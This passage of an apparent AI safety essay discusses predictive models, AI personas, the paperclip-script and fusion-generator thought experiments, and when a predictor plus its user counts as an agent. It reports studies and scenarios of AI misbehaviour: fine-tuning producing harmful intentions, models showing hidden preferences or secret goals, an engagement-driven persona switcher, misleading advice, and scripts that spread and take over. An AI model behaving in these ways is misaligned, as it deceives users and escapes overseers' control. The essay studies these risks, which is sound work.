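A second remedy is to ask about the past, when capable AI systems were less likely to exist. Developers could train a predictor only on old documents, but it would lack later medical knowledge. Or they could train it on everything and have users write prompts that assume a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. The training data would contradict such a prompt, so the predictor may treat it as fiction or as a sign that something has tampered with the records. Removing all machine-written text from the training data may also fail, because a malign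 AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

The hospital could also split the work into many requests, each small enough for a human author to complete. But it couldn't feed one answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight looks even less like human work than research done at a normal pace. The small risk of manipulation in each request would also add up, as it does over a quantilizer's many choices. Accepting only proofs that a computer can check would work better for mathematics, but nobody can formally prove that a drug is safe for patients.

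The last remedy is to ask for less. Users could write a series of prompts that call for better and better work, measure the answers, and stop as soon as they no longer improve. Asking for more after that makes a machine author more likely and brings no benefit. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses hope that careful prompts could safely reach the level of the best work that any conceivable group of people could produce. Beyond that level, the paper predicts that every version of the method will fail, because work that no human society could write would have to come from a machine author.

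### How high is the human ceiling?

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that nothing in the task of predicting human text limits a network to human ability. If a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors, the author only had to multiply, but a network has to factor each product to predict what comes next. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper can mean foreseeing what its authors could not. Predicting someone's mistakes also takes knowledge that the person making them lacks. Critics in the comments mostly accepted that training rewards improvement beyond human level, but objected that we can infer little from this about how far a real network will get.

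A network that has learned more than its sources may also not show it, because an accurate prediction of a weak chess player's moves includes the blunders. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a simple way to remove the blunders. They trained three networks to predict the next move in games from the chess site Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks received the written moves and the results, but no rules, ratings or picture of the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different strengths.

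A setting called *temperature* controls how a program picks a move from a network's forecast. At temperature 1, it draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and close to 0 it almost always plays the most likely one. With the temperature close to 0, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

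Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement as a majority vote. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in some position, and the rest are spread evenly over six different blunders. A program that always plays the most likely move will be right every time. But if 60% of the players make the same blunder, the program will always make it too. This may be why the third network didn't improve, since the stronger group's moves were less varied. Most of the gain came from a few positions. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

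In the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues analyse, a model that draws moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities can't do better on average than the best player in its training data. The improvement comes from a different rule for picking moves, which someone adds after training. Zhang and colleagues stress that this rule removes errors, and that their experiment gives no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

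A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two more ways a model can surpass every source it learned from. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, had simulated experts write about it, and trained a small language model on the results. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made random errors about the rest, the model was over 80% accurate when it picked the most likely answer, which is the same effect as in chess. A model can also do well when the experts share misconceptions, provided each expert writes mostly about what they know. And it can combine facts known to different experts. For example, if one doctor writes that a drug blocks a certain enzyme and another writes that a bacterium needs that enzyme, the model may infer that the drug kills the bacterium.

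These methods don't require the user to describe a superhuman author, so they don't make the predictor more likely to imitate a machine. They produce something like the pooled knowledge of everyone in the data, with many of the slips removed. That could be very useful in medicine, where nobody can read every trial. It is also close to the level of ability that Hubinger and his co-authors thought careful prompts could safely reach. The leading models of late 2026 get part of their ability from reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them how much further prediction alone could go.

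### Are today's assistants still predicted characters?

*Conditioning Predictive Models* warned against a common kind of prompt, a question followed by the label "AI:". A predictor will continue it with what an AI system would say, which may be unsafe. Commercial chatbots use much the same format, with further training to shape the replies.

Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that this further training does not change the basic picture. In their account, a network first learns to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Users then talk mainly to this character, whose goals may differ greatly from anything in the network that simulates it.

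This account can explain why training a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests can also make it produce text expressing a wish to harm people. That result is less surprising if the network is inferring what sort of character would slip flaws into someone's program than if the training changed only how it writes code. The effect disappears when users in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, since a helpful character would also write it then.

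The Assistant mostly resembles a helpful human professional, but it also seems to borrow from fictional AIs. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged that goal. So a predictor that portrays an AI does draw on malign ones, as the 2023 theory predicted, though the researchers had nearly asked for a malign AI in this case.

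Further studies support the idea that these characters form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to character traits. Patterns extracted early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken the same trait in the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out that if the Assistant is a patchwork of many speakers, it may have inherited values that nobody intended. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) treats the account as testable, because the account implies that researchers should be able to learn a lot about an assistant by questioning the pretrained network it came from.

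But the finished models are not pure predictors. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would give Claude a harmless probability puzzle if it landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's message, not write its own reply, so a pure predictor should have given each side about 50%. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task Claude prefers, while the pretrained network typically stayed near 50%.

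Marks and colleagues are unsure how to explain this. The Assistant's preferences may leak into other text, or the network itself may have acquired preferences. They also expect that much more reinforcement learning could create goals that belong to no character, since networks trained that way from scratch have mastered chess and Go without human games to imitate. The persona account did not seem to them to become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially. An online commenter on *the persona selection model* pointed to a forecast in which reinforcement learning eventually outgrows pretraining and distorts the character.

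A goal could also arise from how the network switches between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to keep users talking for as long as possible. The network might learn to try different characters and stay with whichever one holds a particular user's attention. Each character could be sincere, and a researcher who examined them one at a time wouldn't find the network's learned goal of keeping users talking.

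## Can a well-meaning user cause a disaster by following a predictor's advice?

The jeweller who left her diamond unguarded meant no harm, but she relied on a planner that searched a thousand options for the highest score. Several writers on AI safety argue that a user can get an equally bad result without such a planner, by asking an honest predictor a sensible question and acting on the answer. They rely on thought experiments, so the strength of their case depends on which steps they argue for and which they only imagine.

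### A request for paperclips

The 2022 forum post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* is about a developer who has built a text predictor with better intuition than any human who has ever lived. The developer thinks its weaknesses make it safe. It has no goals and keeps no memory between calls, and each call allows about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It has no concept of itself as a particular program on a particular computer, and no information about the date or whom it works for. Its skill comes from many special tricks rather than a general method of reasoning.

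The developer needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model names two online shops. When the developer asks for a better way, it writes a short script that does the following:

1. Ask the model for a list of ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each idea, ask the model in a fresh call for code that carries it out.
3. Run that code immediately.

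The developer reads the script and decides not to run it. If the developer had run it, it might have crashed, or it might have sent thousands of emails and placed a dozen orders. In the story's worst case, one call to the model returns a suggestion to keep track of the remaining time, and another returns a rewrite of the whole script that makes this possible. Later versions add error handling, spread to other computers on the network and shut down their less organised rivals, and eventually everyone dies.

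Each of the model's weaknesses is still there at the end, but something outside the model makes up for it:

| Weakness of the model | What makes up for it in the story |
|---|---|
| No wants | The developer's request supplies the goal |
| No memory | A database on disk stores earlier results |
| Ten seconds of thought per call | A swarm of programs makes a great many calls |
| No knowledge of its surroundings | Commands inspect the computer and put the findings into later prompts |
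| Unreliable code | Many versions run at once, and only one has to survive |

The "tiger" of the title is the skill of finding very good answers. Training on ordinary text gives the model some of this skill. A program that pursues a goal is a very good answer to many requests, so the model can write one even though nobody trained it to build agents and it has no goal of building them. The author adds that the program needn't be clever, since it can be "a bunch of janky generated scripts loosely tied together" that keep calling the model.

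### Which steps hold up?

The author argues properly for only the first step, that such a model could write the script. To do this, the model would need to know that language models can write simple programs, and it would need to be continuing the text of a helpful assistant who also knew this. The claim that a model could write the script was reasonable in 2022 and is clearly true now.

It is less clear why the script would be a *better* answer than the shops. Someone who needs paperclips tomorrow should probably order them. A pure predictor also produces the likeliest continuation rather than the best answer, as with the magazine article that contained no cure for pneumonia. The model in the story isn't quite a pure predictor, though, because it has had some extra tuning, involving human raters, for plausible, informative and honest answers.

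The author imagines this escalation and introduces it with a "maybe". It requires a model that thinks for ten seconds at a time to repeatedly rebuild an unfamiliar system correctly. The script shows what could go wrong. The model made up the name of the command for calling itself. As printed, the script also misspells a variable, so every request for code would leave out the idea to be implemented. More calls can fix random slips like these, but they don't help much if most calls make the same mistake, just as a majority vote doesn't help when most chess players make the same blunder.

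A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger* asked how a model with no concept of itself could notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. The author replied that the prompt can contain this information. If a prompt includes a description of a system made of many calls to a model and a question about what that system should do next, a sensible continuation has to take the description into account. This seems right, though something still has to write the first such prompt. The post also doesn't describe how the swarm of calls gets from paperclips to killing everyone.

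### Is the skill separate from the agent?

Another commenter summarised the post as claiming that agency is "orthogonal" to optimisation power, meaning that a system can have a lot of either without the other. The author called this a reasonable takeaway, and elsewhere gave the example of a dog, which has goals but isn't dangerous. A more critical commenter thought the claim was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms, arguing that people have to think when carrying out a plan as well as when making it, so a system that is bad at acting will also be bad at getting results.

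The author answered that the model in the story does think during the plan, because the scripts query it for each new step after something has happened. Naming a good next action is still different from taking it. The hospital's ordering program works the same way. Almost all of the skill is in the predictor, and the program itself could be twenty lines long.

So the two are separable in principle, but the critic has a point about real systems. Most published text shows finished work and omits the failed attempts, so a network that learned only from text may be better at writing plans than at recovering when they fail. Companies that want a model to complete long tasks train it further on such tasks. The critic also mentioned Yudkowsky's argument that only one line of code separates an oracle from an agent. The critic accepted this for unlimited intelligence but thought it very misleading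 about realistic systems.

### The generator that nobody asked about

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) describes a disaster that involves no scripts or loops. A user asks a future text predictor to design a fusion generator that is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user shares it online, and the world soon has plenty of clean power. But the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The user would have learned this by asking the predictor, but never thought to ask. Other people eventually work it out, and anyone can then build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

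Wentworth draws two lessons. Nobody can take back information once it has spread, so restricting an AI system to reversible actions doesn't help if it can still give out designs. And users can't be relied on to ask the right questions. A table saw is safe enough for an adult because its dangers are fairly obvious. But a powerful predictor is most valuable for problems that people don't understand, where they are also least likely to see the danger.

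A human inventor could make the same mistake without AI, and Wentworth accepts that the predictor isn't essential to the story. Inventors could take courses in spotting unintended uses, and companies could have a separate team try to turn each design into a weapon. Wentworth argues that the ability to notice problems has to grow along with the ability to design things. An inventor who has spent ten years on a generator will know a good deal about how it could fail, none of which may be known to a user who received the plans this morning.

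A few lines of code could add the missing question, "Could someone easily turn this into a weapon?", to every request for a design. A question about the outcome would be better still, such as "How likely is it that publishing this design will kill more than 1,000 people within ten years?" Nobody would then have to think of bombs in advance. The guardrail planned for Scientist AI would use questions of this general kind. It would flag the generator if the forecast was good and the designers had chosen the right harms to ask about.

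Wentworth would probably welcome such a check, because he wants designers to deal with hazards once so that users don't have to do it every time. He compares this with table saws that stop when the blade touches skin. If one user in 10,000 overlooks a fatal hazard, then after 100,000 uses the chance that nobody has overlooked one is less than 1 in 20,000. A commenter objected that people learn from experience, and that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries. If the chance of a disaster stays at 10% a year, there is an 88% chance of at least one within 20 years, but if it starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance stays below 20% however long people go on. However, people usually learn from small accidents, and even the first accident with a garage warhead would be a large one.

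### Does the fusion story show an accident?

A later commenter argued that the scenario is about misuse, because somebody has to build the bomb on purpose. That is correct, but the scenario is easy to change so that nobody intends harm. If the generator leaked radiation, or exploded whenever the builder used impure materials, the same incurious user could kill a lot of people by accident.

Other commenters doubted that the design would ever appear, because a text predictor might continue the prompt with science fiction or the work of a crank. One of them also pointed out a worse problem, that the predictor would imitate inventors who missed the danger. Suppose 99% of the people able to invent the generator would see that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% would miss this and publish. A predictor that continues an article beginning "To make a fusion reactor" will write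 as one of the 1%, so their mistake will appear in every article. A system that predicts facts instead of text wouldn't inherit the mistake.

There is also the practical objection that Wentworth's scenario needs a technology for which the design is the only hard part. According to one commenter, a truck driver built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb as a hobby, using public sources. Such bombs aren't widespread, mainly because the uranium is so hard to get. Wentworth stipulates that the generator is cheap and simple, which is fair in a thought experiment but is little evidence of how common such technologies are.

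### Advice that nobody can check

In the fusion story, the user could have understood the danger. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, considers advice that the user couldn't evaluate even with every question answered. Karnofsky had written out his tool AI as a short program, and Yudkowsky counted four parts of it that nobody knew how to build:

- a part that understands what the user wants
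- a model of the world that can predict the results of actions
- a search that finds good plans without trying every possible one
- a part that explains the chosen plan to the user.

An agent also needs the first three, so leaving out the step where the program acts doesn't save much of the work of making it safe.

Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why the search matters. Researchers took about 30 years to write a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new methods to do it. A planner that beats people at harder problems would also have to invent methods and write its own code. The plan it reported would then depend partly on the goal and partly on which plans those methods happened to find easily.

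A predictor's advice can be hard to explain. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, its full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a program reports that a certain DNA sequence produces a protein that cures cancer, no reader can check the claim just by thinking about it.

The program could instead favour plans that people understand, but then it has to judge explanations by their effects on readers, which Armstrong also criticised as a weakness. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Changing what the program optimises doesn't clearly help. If it optimises for good results, it may tell readers useful falsehoods, and if it optimises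 for their happiness, it may persuade them to take drugs.

These examples are objections to Karnofsky's tool but not to a pure predictor, which doesn't choose explanations based on the effects they would have. A comment under the post, apparently by Karnofsky, proposed a similar solution. A fixed procedure would print the plan and answer questions about it, without optimising for anything. People would study the output, adjust the program until its plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

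Yudkowsky replied that this wouldn't work for AIXI, Karnofsky's example, because nobody could tell which part of an AIXI hypothesis represented the patient. AIXI's goals, like those of the jeweller's planner, could therefore refer only to its inputs. He also doubted that a fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan readable, since someone or something has to choose words the reader will understand.

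Part of this reply now looks wrong. Language models describe plans in ordinary words and usually understand what a user means, though in 2012 Yudkowsky thought no one could specify how to do this. However, these abilities come partly from training on human approval, which gives today's assistants some of the incentive he worried about, to give explanations that sound good.

### Testing instead of understanding

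Users can often check advice without understanding the reasons behind it. A laboratory can make the protein from Yudkowsky's example and test it on cancer cells, then animals, then a few volunteers. In the transcript of Yudkowsky's 2021 discussions with Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, one reader proposed using only solutions that people can verify or test to their satisfaction. The reader also suggested hiding enough facts about human biology and the physical world from the system that it couldn't plan a takeover.

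Testing is a good safeguard for most medicines, but it works less well for a plan that people can carry out only once, such as releasing an engineered mosquito into the wild. Tests also find only what somebody looks for during the period they cover, so a drug that causes dependence after five years will pass a one-year trial. Hiding facts about biology from a system that is supposed to cure diseases would make it much less useful. Researchers need experiments to find out how well people check AI advice in practice.

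Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2012 that he hadn't made much progress on working out how much safety people gain by approving each suggestion. His reply shows that a planning oracle needs careful design, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent that acts without approval.

### Are most ambitious plans dangerous?

Yudkowsky took the argument further in the discussions with Ngo. He thinks most plans that would achieve a very ambitious goal are dangerous, whoever or whatever writes them. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, gave a version of this argument in 2023. Suppose someone picks a plan at random from all those that would achieve something far beyond present technology, with shorter plans more likely to be picked, and presses a button to carry it out. Bensinger expects that this would very probably kill everyone. If he is right, a plan isn't necessarily safe just because its author has no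 goals.

A commenter under *Optimality is the tiger* gave a reason to believe this. People can live only within a narrow range of conditions, including temperature, oxygen levels and exposure to viruses. A plan that changes the world enormously in one respect will probably push some of these conditions out of range. The post's author gave the example of a baseball thrown as fast as physics allows, which would also release a deadly amount of radiation.

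Another commenter pointed out that many highly optimised results are harmless, such as a measurement of a piece of wood that is accurate to the width of an atom. The author agreed about tasks with few options, and gave a dumpling that weighs exactly one kilogram as another harmless example. The claim is therefore about open-ended tasks, where the possible plans include huge changes to the world, which makes it more plausible but less surprising.

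A bigger problem is that nobody picks plans at random. A predictor trained on human text will favour the kinds of plans people write, and people rarely write plans that would kill everyone. Suppose only 1% of the plans that would work are harmless. If the predictor gives each harmless plan 1,000 times the weight of each harmful one, it will pick a harmless plan 91% of the time. Eradicating smallpox was an ambitious goal that people reached with a harmless plan. They vaccinated people and isolated cases instead of removing the humans it infected.

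Bensinger's argument becomes stronger again as the goal gets harder. If only one successful plan in a million is harmless, the same weighting gives only a 0.1% chance of picking a harmless one. Human writing also offers less guidance about goals that no human has come close to reaching. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they surely differ between goals, so it would be a mistake to group a new antibiotic with a machine that copies human brains just because both are ambitious.

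The paperclip post takes its argument too far in one scenario. The developer in the story eventually gives up on factories and asks only for help with existing technologies. The model improves computer chips, which makes AI easier to build, and somebody else then builds a system that kills everyone. But a human engineer who designed a better chip would have contributed to the same disaster, so the scenario is about technical progress in general and tells us little about predictors.

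Yudkowsky is dismissive of attempts to escape the argument by adding one more restriction. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo, compares such attempts to adding pulleys and a waterwheel to a perpetual motion machine that someone has already debunked. The comparison is fair only if the argument about plans is as well established as the physics that rules out perpetual motion, and so far the argument rests on guesses about what a random plan would look like.

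### What each disaster requires

| Thought experiment | What the predictor must be able to do | What the user does | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip script | Write a simple script, then rebuild and coordinate a swarm of programs | Runs the code | Programs now routinely call models in loops |
| Fusion generator | Solve a problem that human engineers haven't solved | Doesn't ask about hazards | Software can add hazard questions automatically |
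| Plan that nobody can check | Plan better than people can | Trusts the plan | Models explain plans in plain words, partly because raters reward it |

The fusion story is the only one in which a user could cause a disaster just by not being curious enough, and a smaller version of it could happen with a mediocre predictor. Someone might ask which two cleaning products to mix to remove a stain, get a correct answer, and never ask whether the mixture gives off poisonous gas. The gas could kill a family, but a disaster that killed a city would require a predictor that can design something much more powerful.

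The paperclip story is the most dated. In 2022, its developer showed ordinary good sense by not running the script. A commenter predicted then that somebody would build a tool to run such code at the press of a button. Coding agents now routinely write and execute commands, so running the script no longer takes an unusually careless user. But these agents usually end with a finished task or an error message, which suggests that a crude script around a capable model isn't enough to bring about the rest of the story. This doesn't cleanly test the original claim, though, because developers have trained the models in these systems to act as agents.

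More capable predictors should make the fusion problem easier to manage, since they would forecast harm more accurately when asked. But they would make Yudkowsky's problem harder, because fewer readers would be able to understand the plans.

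## Is a predictor together with its user an agent?

In the fusion and paperclip stories, the predictor only answers questions, and the harm comes from what somebody does with the answers. Acting on the answers might turn the predictor into an agent, make the user and the predictor an agent together, or leave the user as the only agent. People disagree partly about what "agent" means, but each view leads to different ideas about what to test and whom to blame.

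In February 2025, a summary of the proposal by Bengio and colleagues appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. One commenter argued that the system becomes an agent as soon as people carry out its proposed experiments or follow its advice at all. That claim is too strong. A doctor who reads a thermometer and treats the fever is acting on the reading, but that doesn't make the thermometer an agent.

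Another participant answered that whether a model is an agent depends on how it was trained, not on how it is used. A further comment compared the situation to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Neither the man nor the book understands Chinese, though some of Searle's critics think the whole room does. Similarly, a model and a way of using it might together form an agent even if neither is one alone.

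The most careful reply came from mattmacdermott, a forum member who had posted two of Bengio's earlier proposals there. He agreed that people can turn an oracle into an agent, but rejected the stronger claim that an oracle combined with anyone who acts on its answers is as agent-like as any other system. He worries about powerful agents because they give whichever output will bring about a particular result, even when people try to prevent that result. An agent must therefore adjust its outputs to what the listener is going to do, whereas an oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, which stays the same however the listener responds.

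### A user who does the opposite

*What is an agent?*, a short introduction to the concept, describes a test based on the same idea, in which people begin to do the opposite of whatever a system advises. A system with no goal will keep giving the same advice, while one that aims to make people succeed will start giving the opposite advice.

Suppose drug A cures 80% of patients with an infection and drug B cures 30%. One doctor orders whichever drug a computer predicts is more likely to work. Another doctor dislikes computers and always orders the other drug.

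| System | Doctor orders the better-looking drug | Doctor orders the worse-looking drug |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Reports A 80%, B 30%; 80% recover | Reports A 80%, B 30%; 30% recover |
| Adviser that aims at recovery | Recommends A; 80% recover | Recommends B, so the doctor orders A; 80% recover |

The predictor gives both doctors the same figures, and the contrary doctor's patients do badly. The adviser changes its recommendation depending on the doctor, so 80% of patients recover with either doctor. It does this by misleading the contrary doctor, which helps the patients here, but an adviser with a worse goal could mislead doctors just as easily.

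The test also identifies agents that can only talk. Arbital describes a proposal to make an oracle simply by giving an AI system a text channel and treating its output as suggestions. If nothing else about the system changes, it is still an agent. It acts by writing text, and its readers are part of the environment it tries to optimise. Limiting an agent to text therefore doesn't make it a predictor, just as a predictor doesn't gain a goal when people follow its advice.

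But an answer that changes with the listener isn't always a sign of agency. If a doctor asks the predictor whether a patient will recover, without naming a drug, the accurate answer is 80% for the obliging doctor and 30% for the contrary one, because the two will order different drugs.

Self-fulfilling forecasts, which mattmacdermott set aside in a footnote, are harder to classify. In the petrol example, the chance of a shortage was 0.3 + 0.5p when the newspaper announced p, so only a forecast of 60% was accurate. Suppose drivers instead respond to a high forecast by leaving the car at home, and the chance becomes 0.8 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast is then about 53%. A forecaster that always announces the accurate figure therefore changes its answer when drivers change their behaviour, even if it has no goal involving petrol.

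A system whose goal was to cause shortages would instead announce 100% to the ordinary drivers and 0% to the contrary ones, and the chance of a shortage would be 80% both times. A system acts like an agent when it changes its answers in whatever way keeps some outcome the same. The accurate forecaster's answers also change between the two groups, but the chance of a shortage changes with them, from 60% to 53%.

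### The doctor, the program and the pair

The contrary-user test is a special case of a definition from *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. Informally, an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents are systems moved by reasons. An agent picks an action because it expects the action to lead to something desirable, so it would act differently if it knew that the world worked differently.

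In the paper's example, a mouse looking for cheese on ice is an agent because it would change its route if it knew the ice had become more slippery.

In the hospital example, suppose the bacteria evolve until drug B cures 80% of patients and drug A only 30%. The predictor receives records of the new cases and updates its predicted cure rates. A doctor who orders the drug with the higher predicted rate switches from A to B, and 80% of patients still recover. The doctor and the predictor together adapt to a change in what their actions do, so together they count as an agent.

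It isn't very surprising that a human doctor and a predictor together form an agent. The doctor was already an agent who wanted the patients to live, and the predictor supplied better information, as a good medical journal would.

A short program could take the doctor's place and order whichever drug has the highest percentage. Without the predictor, the program receives no percentages and can't adapt to anything. The predictor alone reports the same percentages for each drug whether or not anyone orders it. Together they switch from A to B when the bacteria change. The comment about the Chinese room was therefore right, at least under this definition, because two parts that each fail the test can pass it together.

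Whether a combination counts as an agent also depends on how the user's choice depends on the predictions. If someone picks the drug by tossing a coin, the choice doesn't respond to the bacteria and the predictor makes no difference. Another commenter in the thread similarly argued that an oracle whose answers affect the world through some random process is probably fine. The doctor who dislikes computers, by contrast, always orders the drug with the lower predicted recovery rate, so he switches from B to A when the bacteria change, and 30% of his patients recover both before and after the change. Judged by behaviour alone, he and the predictor form an agent that works to keep patients ill, and a more accurate predictor would make them better at it.

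The causal approach can also help identify what a combination is aiming at. In the mouse example, if getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting its route to the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The same method would reveal the goal of the jeweller's planner. Suppose the planner changes the locks whenever burglars learn a new trick. An engineer then feeds the security camera a recording, so that the picture no longer depends on the diamond. If the planner stops changing the locks, its goal was the picture. Engineers can run this experiment on a program in a simulation. It is much harder with people, since nobody can alter a hospital manager's world in this way to see whether she cares about patients or about the budget.

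Some systems push the world towards a narrow set of outcomes without passing the test. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C, which makes it an optimiser in the broad sense. But if an electrician crosses the wires so that the heating signal turns on the air conditioning, the thermostat will keep sending that signal as the room gets colder. Similarly, if a man asks a prediction machine what he will do and then mostly does it, his habits become steadily more regular. If he began to do the opposite, neither he nor the machine would do anything to restore the regularity. Optimisers of this kind can do harm, but people can stop them by changing one step in the process.

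### Chess moves and robot code

Raymond D, another forum member, thought that the 2025 proposal drew too sharp a line between agents, such as a chess program, and other systems, such as a classifier. He pointed out that he could easily train a system to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would be an agent only because someone labeled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

Suppose the network gives a knight move a 62% chance of winning, a pawn move 55% and a queen move 31%. A commentator can show these figures to viewers as analysis. A program that always plays the move with the highest figure can use the same network to beat people at chess. Raymond D is right that nothing inside the network changes between these two uses.

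But the test still separates the network from the player. If a faulty program played the move with the lowest figure, a network that predicts results would still rate the queen move at 31%, and the program would lose. An agent that wanted to win through this program would rate the best move lowest. So the example supports the view that the network and the rule together form an agent, while the network alone is a predictor. It also counts against judging a system's safety from the network alone.

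Raymond D also thought that people may build such agents without meaning to. He argued that an oracle's outputs only need to affect the world through some consistent causal process, even without a feedback loop. He agreed that people can choose to create agents but wasn't "totally sure you can easily choose not to". This worry is reasonable, since the chess rule takes only one line of code. But the process also has to favour some outcomes over others. A newspaper that prints every forecast in full is consistent, but it doesn't favour any outcome.

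In the hardest case in the thread, a user asks an oracle what code to put into a robot, and then puts it in. The commenter who raised this case asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could exert "optimization pressure on the world" when people use it this directly.

A question can make the true answer depend on what would bring about an outcome. Suppose a hospital asks, "Which program would be most likely to get this medicine to the patient in room 12?" The true answer is whichever program would work best. If someone swaps the robot's left and right motors, the true answer changes to a program that allows for the swap. If a nurse is likely to block the corridor because she thinks the dose is wrong, the true answer may be a program that takes the robot around her. The predictor's outputs then adapt to resistance, the property that mattmacdermott considered worrying. The predictor still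 has no goal, because this behaviour comes from the question.

The human contributes very little after asking the question. The robot would do the same thing for anyone else who ran whatever code came back, but it would do something different if the goal were "keep visitors out of room 12" instead of "get this medicine to the patient". The stated goal determines what the robot does, while the user only copies code from one machine to another, which a program could do faster.

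This oracle still differs from an agent. Suppose the user secretly plans to run whichever program the oracle ranks last. The honest answer to "Which program would work best if the robot ran it?" stays the same, so the medicine doesn't arrive. An agent that wanted the patient to get the medicine would rank the best program last. Careless wording can remove this difference. If the user asks, "What should you tell me, so that the patient gets the medicine?", the correct answer is whatever statement would have that effect given the user's habits, even if the statement is false.

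mattmacdermott agreed that people can get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or by putting it in a feedback loop. He thought a loop could in principle produce agency as dangerous as long-term reinforcement learning does, but that a plan was much less worrying. The person he was debating found this plausible but not certain. A lot depends on the kind of plan. A written list of instructions can't respond when something unexpected happens, so a nurse who tears it up has stopped it. Robot code reads sensors and chooses new movements as it runs, which makes it more like a feedback loop that somebody has written out in advance.

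Following a plan can also create an agent that no longer needs the predictor or its user. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example of someone who asks how to cure cancer and gets a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. *Tools want to become agents* argues that, for almost any goal, the best plan a tool AI could find is to turn itself into an agent with that goal. It might do this indirectly, by arranging for people to consult it often and always follow its advice. This argument applies to tools that search for plans. A predictor wouldn't arrange anything of its own accord, but a planner could find the same plan by searching the predictor's forecasts.

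### When a person supplies the missing parts

If a pair can be an agent, the usual lists of what makes an AI system dangerous need another look. In an essay on existential risk from power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concentrates on systems that combine three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
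- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives and carries them out, guided by a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

Carlsmith treats advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness as properties of the AI system, but a person and a machine could have all three between them. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI system that is superb at breaking into computers and influencing opinion but never plans anything by itself. Officers decide which governments to infiltrate, when to hide and how to respond if someone notices. The system supplies the skill and the officers supply the planning and awareness, so the victims are no better off than if the system had planned the operation itself.

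Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, is a partial precedent. The worm had no goals, and people spent years planning the attack. But it spread well beyond its target, which shows that a weapon without goals can also do things its owners did not plan.

With a good predictor, the person would have even less to supply. A system that can forecast the results of any action, including seizing a power grid or bribing a general, already has most of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, although it uses this knowledge only when someone asks. The person needs to provide a goal and the right questions, and a planning program can generate the questions.

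The objection that this argument doesn't challenge Carlsmith is correct. If the officers supply the planning and the awareness, the organization as a whole has all three properties, and the argument has only moved agency elsewhere. By the causal definition, the predictor and its users together are an agent, so any disaster they caused would be caused by an agent.

Defenders of the argument can reply that it still matters whether the agency is in the user or in the network, for three reasons. First, governments already know how to restrict who uses a system, through laws and access controls, while keeping goals out of a network is an unsolved technical problem. Second, a group of people directing a machine have to communicate, spend money and move equipment, which investigators can look for. Third, one person can direct only so many systems at once, which limits how fast the danger grows.

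How much these differences matter depends on how much the people still do. An officer who spends five minutes on each decision makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour day. A program that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 in a day, and copying it costs almost nothing. Once the officer only types in a goal, like the user with the robot, human attention no longer limits the number of decisions. Investigators also have less evidence, since one person with a script has nobody to send messages to. Laws and access controls lose less of their value, because somebody still has to obtain the predictor.

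The argument also makes a weaker claim, that capable systems without their own agency will arrive well before capable agents, which would make people directing these systems the more urgent danger. This was more plausible a few years ago, before companies trained their leading models to plan and act. As a result, the danger from people directing AI systems and the danger from AI agents are arriving at about the same time.

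### What depends on the word "agent"

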